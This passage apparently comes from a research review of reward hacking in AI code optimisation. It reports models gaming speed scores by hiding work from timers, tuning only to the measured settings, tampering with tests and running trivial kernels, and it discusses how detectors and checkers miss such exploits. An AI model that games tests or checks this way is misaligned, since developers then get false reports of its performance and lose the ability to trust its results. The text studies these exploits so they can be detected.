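A very large speedup seems to be a warning sign for some kinds of exploit but not others. A program that hides its work from the timer can show almost any speedup, so the largest scores are likely to be false, as they were at Sakana. A program tuned to the measured settings does run fast in them, so its speedup looks like an honest one. In *Metal-Sci* (2026), an earlier paper by Gallego, Opus and Gemini made the same structural change to the statistical sampling program. Opus wrote versions for only the three measured sizes, and its program gave wrong results at a fourth. Gemini's program also handled other sizes and worked correctly.

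Sometimes a false score does not stand out. SpecBench consists of 30 programming tasks, such as building a database or an operating system kernel. Almost every agent passed nearly all of the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. Looking for outliers among the visible test scores would therefore not have found the bad programs.

#### Longer searches

Longer searches can increase the share of false gains. In the workshop study, the gap between the share of tasks with a faster kernel and the share with faster training grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Most of the real improvements may be found in early steps, while later steps produce programs that only score well.

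In contrast, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) found that later generations of agents exploited the score less often than earlier ones on 38 kernel tests. Each agent could rewrite the software that guided its work, and a selection process kept the agents with higher grades on other tasks. The experiment doesn't identify which changes caused the decline, but it shows that selecting for a high score doesn't always make exploits more common.

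### False alarms and large gains that held up

Two of the 16 programs that failed Gallego's test had real speedups. One, the wave simulation, ran 1.26 times as fast as the starting program in the measured settings. In the new setting, both programs used 97% of the available hardware capacity, so no program could have been much faster. Checking how close the starting program was to the hardware limit would have prevented this false alarm.

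Searching the code for suspicious patterns can also cause false alarms. Gallego recommends looking for code that tests which setting it is running in, and this search found every exploit that used an explicit test. But it would presumably also flag one of Opus's programs that had separate, equally well-tuned code for every setting, and that program's gain was real. The search would also miss a program that fell to 0.34 times the original speed in the new setting, because its code contained no such test.

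Several very large gains passed the test. Opus's hash chain program was about 17 times as fast in both the measured and the new settings. On the cryptographic lookup task, where Gemini's speedup of 36.5 was false, models also found changes that still gave speedups of 4.8 to 27 with a different number system. A learner that rejected every speedup above 3 would have lost all of these. The programming record set by TTT-Discover, described earlier, also passed a check by the competition's organisers.

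For some tasks, it is debatable whether a large gain is real. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, excluded 43 KernelBench tasks from its tests because of problems such as outputs that hardly depended on the input. In one type of task, the program had to convert a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and then average them. The average of n such shares is always 1/n, so a program could skip the calculation and return the right answer. The reward for this speedup would be true if the designer wanted only the answer, but corrupted if the designer wanted a fast way to do the calculation. The Stanford lab has since repaired or replaced many of the faulty tasks.

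### How well language models detect exploits

Since nobody can read all the code that models write, developers often use another model to look for exploits. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested this approach in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* using TRACE, a set of 517 records of AI coding sessions. A model wrote the records and three software engineers checked them. The AI behaves honestly in 249 of the sessions, and the rest contain 54 kinds of exploit, from tampering with tests to gaming time limits.

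The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged sessions one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Both figures are macro F1 scores, although the paper describes the 63% as the share of exploits detected. Macro F1 averages one score for identifying exploits and another for identifying honest sessions, and both missed cases and false alarms lower each score. On an even mix of honest and dishonest sessions, tossing a coin would score about 50%, so 45% suggests that the detector gave the same verdict far too often. The score doesn't show whether missed exploits or false alarms were more common. A designer needs to know, because missed exploits let in corrupted rewards while false alarms throw away real ones.

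Comparing sessions helped more when a group contained more honest ones, probably because the exploits then stood out. This could be a problem in training, because if most of a model's answers use the same exploit, the honest answer looks unusual. Detectors also had more trouble with exploits that take an understanding of the task's purpose to recognize than with those visible in the form of the code, while people did well on both.

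Asking an agent to check its own work gave mixed results. In one version of the workshop study, the agent looked for exploits in its work every time it set a new best score. The rate of false gains fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on KernelBench but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on the contest problems. Reviews after a random 15% of steps also helped on KernelBench, but reviews after 10% or 20% did not, so part of the improvement may be chance. The reviews only gave the agent advice, and a false gain still earned the same score.

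### Undetected exploits and lost gains

All of these rates depend on what the researchers could detect. If a checker catches 60% of exploits, never flags legitimate code and flags 18% of programs, the true rate is 30%. Li and colleagues' checker caught roughly 60% of the exploits they knew about, and it may catch a smaller share of new ones. The Stanford lab reports that new exploits keep appearing after it fixes the old ones, and that the new ones are often harder to find. It recommends inspecting any program with a very high score by hand, even after all the automatic checks.

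A falling rate can also mean that a model has learned exploits that the check misses. Liu and colleagues trained their model with the execution check and apparently used the same check to measure the fall from 20% to 3%. A program that runs one trivial kernel of its own would pass this check. They found such programs, including one whose kernel accounted for only 0.014% of the running time, but they call this "lazy optimization" and count it separately from exploits. To discourage it, they added a reward for the share of running time spent in the model's own kernels.

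Baronio and colleagues, in contrast, count a program as reward hacking if it speeds up minor operations and leaves the main one to PyTorch. Such a program gets zero reward, even though it may be faster than the reference. Liu and colleagues note that some of PyTorch's main operations, such as convolutions, use highly tuned code that their models struggled to match, so leaving them alone can be sensible. Baronio and colleagues' system applies its rule before measuring speed, so there is no record of how many real gains it rejected or how large they were.
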